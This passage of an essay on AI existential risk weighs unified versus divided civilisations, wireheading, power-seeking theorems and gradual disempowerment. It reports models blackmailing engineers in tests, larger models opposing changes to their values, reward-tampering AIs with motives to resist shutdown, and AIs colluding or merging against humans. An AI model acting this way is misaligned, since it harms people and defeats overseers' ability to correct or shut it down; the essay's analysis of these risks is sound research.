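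Another, more pessimistic theory is that growth keeps creating crises, and a civilisation has to innovate faster and faster to escape them. Universe Today's *Maybe We Don't Hear From Aliens Because They Choose To Go Silent* says that such a civilisation either collapses or notices the danger in time and puts long-term stability ahead of growth. That change might be easier for a unified civilisation, since no rival could gain by continuing to grow.

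We don't know which of these descriptions is right, and that uncertainty affects humanity's estimated chance of survival. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the hazard will soon fall almost to zero should give humanity nearly a 10% chance of lasting a million years, even if they assign the other 90% to a constant hazard of 0.1% per century. The 0.005% figure is right only for someone certain that the hazard will never change.

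### When does unifying lower the total?

We can now compare a divided civilisation with a unified one. Let *c* be the chance per century that conflict between independent powers kills everyone, and *s* the chance that some other shared disaster does. After unification, conflict between powers disappears and *s* changes to *s′*, which should be lower if the new authority plans well. But there is a new risk, *e*, that the authority's own failure kills everyone. The negligible chance of ten separate deaths can be left out, so unifying lowers the total when

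*e* + *s′* < *c* + *s*.

Suppose that half of the 0.1% in the example comes from conflict and half from other disasters, and that central planning halves the risk from other disasters. For unification to lower the risk of extinction, *e* then has to stay below 0.075% per century. If the ten settlements have merged so completely that one failure would destroy them all, the merged system has to be more than 13 times as safe as each settlement was. If it fails as often as a single settlement did, unification makes extinction about ten times as likely.

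The outcome depends largely on what gets unified. If one authority controls the most dangerous weapons but towns keep their own food, power and software, unification removes most of *c* and adds little to *e*. People could survive that authority's collapse. An authority that also runs every farm and power station from one system might prevent the same wars, but its collapse could be fatal. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies and regions within it, which seems the best answer to Schwitzgebel. Somebody would have to ensure that the authority kept allowing those differences when they became inconvenient.

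Unifying may itself be dangerous, particularly if one group tries to conquer the others, although Bostrom points out that trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* separates one-off risks like this from risks that continue while a situation lasts. Suppose that unifying would cut the continuing risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05% per century. Over a thousand years, unifying would improve the odds of survival only if the transition had less than about a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. Over a million years, even a transition with a 50% chance of killing everyone would raise the odds of survival from about 0.005% to 0.34%.

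That second result shows how easily a very long time horizon can appear to justify a terrible gamble. It also leaves out the option of waiting. If people could make the transition much safer by spending a century on it, the delay would add only one more century of the old hazard, a risk of 0.1%.

### How could a unified system end itself?

If everyone depended on a single AI, it could end human life by stopping, even if it had never intended to harm anyone. With many AIs, the others could take over the work of one that broke down.

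An AI could stop working by *wireheading*, which means seizing its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to encourage. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it observes. A reward-seeking agent chooses the box because it can get the maximum reward of 1 at every step inside, and expects less than 1 on average outside. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking goals or accurate predictions would do the same, though their arguments weren't complete proofs. An agent seeking knowledge would not consistently choose the box.

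One of Schwitzgebel's readers raised a similar idea about aliens who become addicted to computer games. He thought it unlikely that millions of separate minds would all become addicted, especially if those who paid attention to the outside world left more descendants. If they had first merged into one mind, only that mind would need to become addicted.

A wireheaded superintelligence might not stay passive, however. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that tampers with its own reward has a motive to preserve itself, since the reward ends if someone switches it off. It might then see humans as a threat and kill them deliberately, as discussed earlier.

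Capping an AI's reward would seem safer, because cheating could then never earn much. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with small AI agents in simple grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three "needs", for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. These could grow over time, and the agent received a reward for relieving them. Some agents had an extra button that reset all three needs at once. With or without the button, no agent could collect more than 0.75 in total from relieving its needs, and in the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, finishing the task could always earn more than that. The best strategy for an agent with the button was to press it once or twice and then finish the task.

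Without the button, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. With it, they learned it in only 2 of 80. In a second grid world, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and 0 of 20 with it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, agents learned the first task in every run Metoyer tried. The agents with the unpenalised button kept behaving almost at random, so the easy reward seems to have prevented them from learning, rather than led them to work out that cheating was better. A superintelligence that could work out the best strategy might avoid this problem, but the experiment shows that capping the reward isn't enough to keep a learning system at its task.

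A system with a finite goal could also stop working once it reached that goal. If its only aim were to build a certain number of houses, it would have no reason to keep running the water supply after building them. People might manage without the system if they had kept the necessary skills and tools, but in Schwitzgebel's superorganism they would not have. Even a finite goal might keep a system running for a long time, though, because the system could never be completely certain that it had counted the houses correctly.

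### Mistakes that nobody corrects

An agent can't learn from its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a consequence of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Each time AIXI survives a real risk, it becomes more inclined to believe that there was no risk. If it keeps surviving, its estimate of the danger on the path it is following approaches zero, whatever the true danger is. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

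Suppose a unified civilisation initially thinks a technology is equally likely to carry a 1% risk of extinction per century or no risk. After 30,000 years without a disaster, it should put the chance that the technology is dangerous below 5%. That reasoning is sensible, but if the technology is dangerous, the next century still carries a 1% risk. If ten separate settlements used the same dangerous technology, one would die out about every thousand years, and the survivors would soon identify the cause.

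Mistakes about values could last even longer. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable for ever, so its founders' mistakes might never be corrected. Robin Hanson has long worried that a world government might decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid people to settle space. He took some comfort in thinking that existing kinds of government were probably too incompetent to hold a whole world together for long.

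In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a more capable world government could be given the wrong goal and achieve it. Under "futarchy", a system he favours, people choose measurable goals and betting markets help to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself and keep its residents happy might do both very well. It could prevent any rival from emerging while gradual changes in culture allowed the population to shrink "comfortably toward extinction", even if nobody wanted that result. Hanson also thinks a large regional futarchy with a better long-term goal might be what humanity needs to reach the stars.

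The opposite problem is a system with unstable goals. In the forum post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, Raiden (2016) imagines an AI whose goal changes whenever the AI examines it, or one whose goals contradict each other. Most such systems would crash harmlessly, but a few might become powerful first and destroy both themselves and their makers. The commenter turchin objected that some of the makers would probably survive, as might any space probes the AI had already sent out. Raiden replied that an unstable AI might get hold of destructive technology long before it could build such probes. This is possible, but if the AI broke down after people lost control of it, they might also get a second chance.

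### Choosing to stop

An intelligent agent won't necessarily try to stay alive, though people often assume it will. In the idealised setting that Martin and colleagues studied, this depends on the range of the agent's rewards. The agent receives a reward at each step, and death counts as zero because no more rewards arrive. An agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1 avoids certain death, but one whose rewards are all negative takes the first opportunity to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward wouldn't normally change an agent's choices, but here it can make an agent that would have avoided death seek it. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to make an AI shut itself down before it became too powerful, though they admit that a suicidal AI would be dangerous too.

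A superintelligence might also choose extinction for us out of kindness. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines one that shares our values and understands them better than we do. It discovers that conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they realise, and that evolution has given them an "existence bias" that hides this. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came into existence. Most anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to create new people, want humanity to stop having children, without killing anyone. Metzinger sees no reason why the machine would try to preserve itself. If it applied its conclusion to animals and to itself, consciousness and intelligent activity might end as well.

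He offers this as a thought experiment and gives it no probability. Its factual premise might be false, or the superintelligence might make it false by helping us to suffer less. He also expects humans would immediately declare war on such a machine. In a divided world, one group could accept the machine's argument and die out while others continued to have children, whereas a singleton could impose the decision on everybody.

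There has never been a world government, so we can't use history to estimate how often one would choose to end its civilisation. If it did so as often as individual people kill themselves, about 13 per 100,000 a year, it would have a 98.7% chance of surviving for a century but only a 26% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. This comparison is probably too pessimistic for a human government, because many people would have to agree and go on agreeing for years. Many historical mass suicides also followed a lost battle, when a community preferred death to capture, and a unified civilisation would have no enemy to lose to. A single superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's agreement, so it would lack the protection that human governments get from having to persuade people.

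## Is a single unified agent a realistic assumption?

The direct argument for extinction assumes that the system keeps the same goals (premises D2, D4 and D6) and that nobody can overrule it (D5 and D6). Intelligence alone doesn't seem to guarantee either. Humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth, yet they contradict themselves, change their minds and have never had a world government. A superintelligence might be more unified than we are, but we would need a reason to expect that.

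### Would its goals be consistent?

The usual argument is that an agent with inconsistent goals can be exploited. For example, an AI running a factory might prefer making ships to trains, cars to ships, and trains to cars. If it is making trains, a trader can charge it a dollar to switch to ships, another to switch to cars, and a third to switch back to trains. The AI accepts each offer because it prefers the new product to the current one, but it ends up making trains again with three dollars less. Philosophers call this a money pump because the trader can repeat the cycle until the AI runs out of money.

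An agent that avoids all such traps, the argument continues, must act like an *expected utility maximiser*. It gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average:

expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × its utility).

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet four conditions. Completeness means the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles like the factory's. Independence means mixing both options with the same chance of some other outcome doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Continuity means no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

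The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this theorem doesn't show an agent will lose money or otherwise suffer for breaking one of the conditions. Showing that takes a separate argument for each condition, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails. His example of incomplete preferences is someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her choose the egg, so she must have a gap in her preferences, which completeness forbids.

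A trader could try to exploit that gap in her preferences. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer either. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar. But nothing forced her to make the second swap. If she knows which trades are coming, she can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule protects her from every money pump of this kind, and Thornley shows that it never makes her act against her preferences.

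The rule applies only after she has turned down the egg and the dollar. If someone had offered her just the egg or the album at the start, she might have taken either, so she hasn't acquired a preference for the album over the egg. She loses nothing, even though her preferences still don't fit the formula.

Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the conditions as requirements of rationality. Even if he is right, training may not produce agents that meet them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the more modest claim that agents face pressure towards consistency but won't necessarily reach it. This is convincing for cycles, because an agent that notices it is wasting money has a reason to stop, but less convincing for gaps, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule has nothing to fix.

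Gaps in an AI's preferences could be useful for safety. An AI with no preference between shutting down today and running for another year would have no reason to use resources to bring about either. If the coherence argument worked, we should expect a clever AI to close that gap by itself.

Consistency isn't necessarily dangerous either. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even trivial agents can satisfy the four conditions. A program whose only goal is to translate its current sentence could be consistent and have no reason to seek power over the world.

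### Would consistent goals lead it to seek power?

According to premise D4, almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and remove rivals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a perfectly rational superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible ones. In a one-off decision between any two actions, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, the superintelligence is equally likely to prefer either, because for every set of desires that favours one action, there is an equally likely set that favours the other.

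With three or more actions, the odds become slightly uneven. Our uncertainty about how much a random agent will value an action is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the action's possible results. This is 1 for an action with a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss between two results and 0.5 if four are equally likely. The more predictable action has a wider range of possible values, so it more often turns out to be the best option, and also the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. When decisions come in stages, he also finds biases towards keeping one's current desires and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival or gathering resources.

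Gallow assumes that an AI's desires are drawn at random because the argument he is testing relies on the vast range of possible minds. In practice, companies train AIs to complete long tasks that take money, computers and electricity, and that training may produce desires that favour gaining resources far more often than random ones would. His result therefore weakens the purely logical argument but hardly affects one based on how companies build AI.

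Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. Rhyss Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't irrational to stop pursuing it. That seems right as a point about rationality, but an agent that still has a goal and expects to lose it has an obvious reason to prevent the loss.

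A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 seems to support D4. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains it with a small maze in which an agent can either shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms. Shutdown is a single state, while each room has several states the agent can move between. If shutdown has a reward of 3 and the states in the rooms have rewards of 2 or less, the agent shuts down. But if we shuffle the rewards among the states, the 3 will usually end up in a room, because the rooms contain more states. Roughly, the theorem is that at least as many shufflings favour the choice that leaves more options as favour the one that leaves fewer.

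Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it predicts behaviour, since an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most shufflings now favour Dreamland over the rooms. If that tells us what real agents would do, we have an easy way to make them safe. But if a clever agent would see Dreamland as just another kind of shutdown, then counting states is not a good reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

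Thorstad also distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that agents will seek power, and that agents will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so.

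He tried to show that real systems are less simple by telling GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But one answer in a chat is weak evidence, since the Claude models that blackmailed engineers in tests had also learned to behave well in chat. D4 therefore depends on what goals training produces, and nobody can settle that by proving theorems about all possible goals.

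### Do today's models act consistently?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Then they swapped the order and asked again, in case the model tended to pick whichever came first. From the answers, they estimated the utility of each outcome, with some allowance for randomness:

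chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns the result into a probability.

This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes produced a cycle like the factory's, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose between each pair at random. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

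Some of these preferences bear on the direct argument. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, as we would expect from D6. But they were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which counts against D4. These findings are based on what the models said they preferred, and because they had to answer "A" or "B", the test couldn't easily distinguish indifference from a gap like the one between the egg and the album.

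Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail at something fail in the same way each time. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. One measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors have no consistent part scores 1.

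The tasks included science questions, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about AI safety. On all of them, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder tasks take longer. But even among attempts at the same task, longer ones were more incoherent, though about as successful. When asked a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

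Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In one family of models, consistency improved with size on easy questions but stayed the same, or perhaps fell, on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

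That conclusion needs some care, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.05 of each. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, yet the large model has a quarter of the total error and half the variance. The researchers also believe that their tasks had the right targets. They worry that if a company trained an AI towards the wrong target, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrank, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

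Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether it acts the same way each time it attempts a given task. A person can consistently prefer being fit and still exercise erratically. D2 requires both a stable preference and the ability to act on it through thousands of steps, and neither team observed an AI pursuing a goal of its own for months.

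Incoherent failures haven't stopped models from improving at long tasks. A model can fail incoherently and still complete long tasks if it fails rarely enough. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured the length of task that a model completes half the time (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). For the best public models, that length was up to 27 hours of a skilled person's work.

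### One winner or many?

D5 requires one system to gain so large an advantage that nobody can stop it. The best-known way this could happen is rapid self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. A rival only a month behind would be unable to compete near the end.

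*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that this kind of growth is very unlikely to last, partly because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18.

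Whether this prevents runaway growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *I* be the ability of AIs that do all their own research, and suppose each unit of research adds a smaller percentage as *I* rises, in proportion to 1/*I*^b. Then

growth rate of *I* = constant × *I*^(1 − b).

Growth speeds up if *b* is less than 1, stays exponential if *b* equals 1, and slows if *b* is more than 1. Chips became roughly three million times better between 1971 and 2014 (about 21.5 doublings), while research productivity fell 18-fold, which gives a *b* of about 0.2. If AI research followed the same pattern, and AIs did all of it, growth would speed up. But this calculation overstates the case for an explosion, because it ignores the time it takes to run experiments and build factories. The middle position in *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* seems reasonable. It holds that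 the most extreme versions of the hypothesis are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

As of December 2026, no company has a decisive lead. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. METR found that the length of tasks AIs can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as its rivals can, which is a valuable advantage but far too small to take over the world.

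If progress continues at this pace, we should expect several powerful AIs, and public open-weight models would be very hard for a future leader to recall. But we can't infer from the present situation what will happen if AIs take over AI research, because a lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. Public models also understate the leaders' capabilities, since the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. A government could also merge the projects in its territory or seize one of them.

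People could also choose to hand power to a single system. Governments might agree to let one AI enforce a ban on engineered plagues, for example, and then come to depend on it for everything else. Drexler doubts that competition would push leaders to give up strategic decisions. Good strategy usually matters more than speed, so they could ask an AI for several plans and choose one themselves. This works less well for decisions that have to be made in seconds, such as how to respond to a cyberattack.

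Drexler questions whether superintelligence would be a single agent. He expects it to take the form of many services, such as translation, engineering design, research and the development of new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but the collection as a whole needn't have any goals.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar future. To produce a financial report, one AI agent might use a second to find the news, a third to extract figures from company filings and a fourth to analyse them. None of the four could produce the report alone. A larger network of this kind might do everything a person can do, even if no single agent in it could. This arrangement also costs less than using the most powerful model for every task, because simple tasks don't need it.

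A system with many parts can still act as one. A corporation may employ thousands of people who want different things and still pursue a single strategy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could similarly become agents themselves. This might happen suddenly if someone introduced better software for assigning work among them. People might not notice at first, because each agent would still look harmless when tested alone. So the case for many AIs is much weaker when they all work for one owner than when they belong to different owners with different interests.

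### Are a million copies one agent?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect copies of an AI to work towards the same goal, but this depends on whether the goal refers to the particular copy that has it. If the goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, a million copies have no reason to fight over who makes them. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, two copies will be in conflict when the last computer has room for only one, even though their software is identical. Copies of today's models already work for opposing sides. For example, two rival companies may use the same model to bid for the same contract.

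The results of Hägele and colleagues suggest another problem. If a model gives a different answer almost every time, its copies will often disagree. Pooling their answers could partly solve this. When the researchers averaged several attempts by the same model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging 32 attempts cut it to about 1/32. Bias stayed the same. A group of copies could therefore be more consistent than any one of them, but pooling wouldn't correct the mistakes they share. Averaging is also much harder in the real world, where the copies can't all try something and then undo it.

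Copies would also have practical advantages over a human organisation. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies could exchange information very quickly, and that a coordinating AI could deal with each one directly instead of through layers of managers. But copies that worked in different places for years might learn different things and become less alike, unless something kept resetting them.

Separate models might cooperate against us too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to rank outcomes more similarly, even when different companies made them, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. Similar preferences might make it easier for them to agree, but could also make them competitors, as when two people want the same house. Drexler argues that collusion between AIs is fragile and that their users could easily disrupt it. His argument seems most plausible while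 humans still choose which AIs to use and check one against another, and less plausible once AIs do most of the checking.

The copies would be just as dangerous without sharing one mind, because a million separate minds that always act together are as hard to defeat as one.

### How far can one agent reach?

No signal can travel faster than light. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, more than four years to reach the nearest star, and about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

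The speed of light would hardly limit a superintelligence on Earth. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would experience the 0.07-second signal delay as most of a day, so its parts might have to make many decisions alone. But it could still respond to any human threat almost at once, so the delay would not protect people.

A system that expands to other stars has to delegate, because nobody at the centre could control the Galaxy the way a government controls a city. Suppose a settlement 10,000 light years away stops following instructions. The centre finds out 10,000 years later. If it sends a fleet at a tenth of the speed of light, the fleet arrives after another 100,000 years. By then, the settlement has had 110,000 years to prepare, and perhaps to found settlements of its own.

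A galactic system could still be unified if its founders sent every settlement the same goals, along with local guards to enforce them. This would be easier for digital agents than for humans, because each settlement could store many copies of its goals and correct any that changed. It would be harder to ensure that all the settlements kept interpreting those goals the same way as they learned new things. If a million settlements each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of permanently drifting from the shared goals, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. This might not matter if nearby loyal settlements could contain any that drifted.

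### Could everyone die without a single agent?

If AIs remain divided, D5 fails, but humanity could still lose control and perhaps die out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI planning to take over. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even the cruellest governments in history relied on people, and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet people's basic needs.

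AI could remove that dependence. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. People might try to use politics to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would have more and more money to spend on politics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, which means no single agent causes it.

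People's incomes could grow for a while even as their share of scarce resources shrinks. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from nearly all of it to 5%. Human income is then about five times what it was. But the supply of land is limited, and if humans and AIs spend the same fraction of their income on it, humans can buy only 5% of it. That might still be enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the human share of income could keep falling until people couldn't afford food or energy.

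Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the strikes, bans and political movements that might slow the process down or reverse it. He expects that fear of powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval even before such AI exists. This makes it less likely that people will lose power gradually without a struggle, particularly if they act while companies still need them. But upheaval isn't necessarily safer, because a country that slowed down might fear being overtaken by one that didn't, and either might give its AIs more power to win.

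Whether people who had lost their influence would also die depends partly on how fiercely the AIs competed. If two AIs started equal, and one grew by 10% a year while the other grew by 9.9% because it set aside land for people, the faster-growing one would take about 5,000 years to gain 99% of their combined resources. An AI that made room for people could therefore survive for a long time in peaceful competition, but it might not in an all-out war of the kind Christiano feared.

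The AIs might also make a bargain. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight for control of everything, but the war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would be better off with any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. They might even build a joint successor to pursue a weighted mixture of their goals:

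*w* × (utility to the first AI) + (1 − *w*) × (utility to the second AI).

That successor would be a single agent to everyone else, and D5 could be true after all. Humans would have nothing to bargain with if they could not win or spoil the war.

Humans might still benefit if one of several AIs cared about them. Keeping humans alive takes so few resources that the other AIs could agree to it in exchange for a small favour. If ten AIs each had an independent 20% chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one did would be about 89%. But if they had all learned similar values from similar data, their chances wouldn't be independent, and the chance that at least one cared could be as low as 20%. Having more AIs would also make it more likely that at least one wanted humans dead.

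The table shows how the absence of each kind of unity affects each premise of the direct argument. The last row covers the separate route to extinction through competition.

| Premise | Without unity of control | Without unity of goals | Without unity of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1. Someone builds a superintelligence | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| D2. It works persistently towards long-term goals | Unaffected | Fails | Unaffected |
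| D3. Its goals give no lasting weight to human survival | Unaffected for that system, but a rival might care about us | Weaker, because some of its parts might care about us | Unaffected |
| D4. It has reasons to take resources and remove rivals | Unaffected | Much weaker | Unaffected |
| D5. Nobody can stop it | Fails, unless the rivals bargain and act as one | Weaker, because its parts might oppose one another | Unaffected |
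| D6. It keeps its power and goals for long enough | Fails | Fails | Unaffected |
| Extinction through competition | Still possible, and perhaps more likely | Still possible | Still possible |

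## Could advanced AI end or reduce conscious life?

The number of conscious minds in a superintelligence, if it has any, makes no difference to its ability to kill us, but it matters a great deal for what would be left afterwards. If only unfeeling machines were left, nothing would matter to anyone, even though their world might look exactly like one full of machines that enjoy their existence, with the same factories and the same probes sent out.

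Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. Advanced AI could leave the world with less of it in three ways: systems that feel nothing could replace beings that do, many minds could merge into one or a few, or conscious beings could survive in smaller numbers or with worse lives. Only complete replacement would end consciousness, and most of the debate is about that.

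### Would competition favour systems that feel nothing?

In a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined people who copy their minds into computers and then compete for work. An uploaded accountant might find it cheaper to buy a standard module for arithmetic than to use her own. Later she might buy modules for planning, memory and dealing with clients. Anyone who refused would earn less and could afford fewer copies of themselves. Even if nobody intended it, the economy might eventually consist of modules trading services with one another, none of them enough like a person to have experiences.

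In his 2014 book, Bostrom described a society of economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit", like a Disneyland without children. He offered this as a possibility, not a forecast. Competition would lead to it only if consciousness used resources that a competitor could save by doing without it. If the most efficient way to organise a capable mind happens to produce experience, competition would preserve consciousness.

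The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a superintelligence would be conscious. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020, first published in 2016), she points out that humans use conscious attention mainly for new and difficult tasks. An experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so it might rely on unconscious processing all the time and remove consciousness from its own design to save effort. Engineers might also avoid creating conscious AI, because a company whose care robots could suffer would face accusations of slavery.

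Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, gave two reasons to hope that advanced AI would be conscious. First, a superintelligence would never run out of hard problems, because mathematics contains problems of any difficulty and because it would always gain by outthinking any rivals. Second, a large system can't act coherently for long unless its parts share information widely, which many theories tie to consciousness.

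A takeover by one superintelligence would affect these reasons differently. A commenter replied that a superintelligence would not permit rivals to exist, leaving it only nature and mathematics to struggle with. But a system that controls a whole planet needs more internal coordination, which strengthens the argument from information sharing. Another commenter, who designs AI systems, saw nothing special about the routines that share information and no reason they should produce experience. Schwitzgebel agreed that sharing isn't enough by itself, but he thinks it makes an already sophisticated system a better candidate for consciousness.

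Some evidence suggests that wide sharing can arise without anyone designing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word that the model could say but often doesn't. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" becomes active, even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes were using the same pattern.

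The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space. When they removed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell to nearly zero. This supports Schwitzgebel, because training produced a shared space that Claude needed for flexible thinking. It also partly supports Schneider, because Claude kept its practised skills after the removal, and the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of its internal activity. A superintelligence with more practised skills might use such a space less often, but it would still need one as long as it faced unfamiliar problems. These results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

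### How the answer depends on the theory

Suppose engineers copy a woman's brain into a program, neuron by neuron, and the program talks and jokes just as she did. The main theories disagree about what consciousness requires, and so about whether the program is conscious.

*Functionalism* defines a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes you pull your hand away. In its computational form, the theory implies that any machine running the right program would have the same experiences we do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the dispute over whether a simulated mind would be conscious by comparing a simulated hurricane, which makes nobody wet, with a simulated calculator, which really adds. Functionalists think the mind is like the calculator, so a simulated mind would be conscious.

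*Global workspace theory* describes the brain as a collection of specialized processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when a small shared channel broadcasts it to all of them. The copied brain would have such a channel. A successor that engineers designed from scratch might not, if it consisted of separate services that never pooled their information. Bostrom's economy of modules would probably be unconscious for this reason.

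The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* ties consciousness to hardware. In this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its physical parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. An ordinary computer moves data back and forth between memory and processor, and its transistors constrain one another very little. Run on such a computer, the copied woman would therefore feel little or nothing, but the same program might be conscious on chips built more like a brain.

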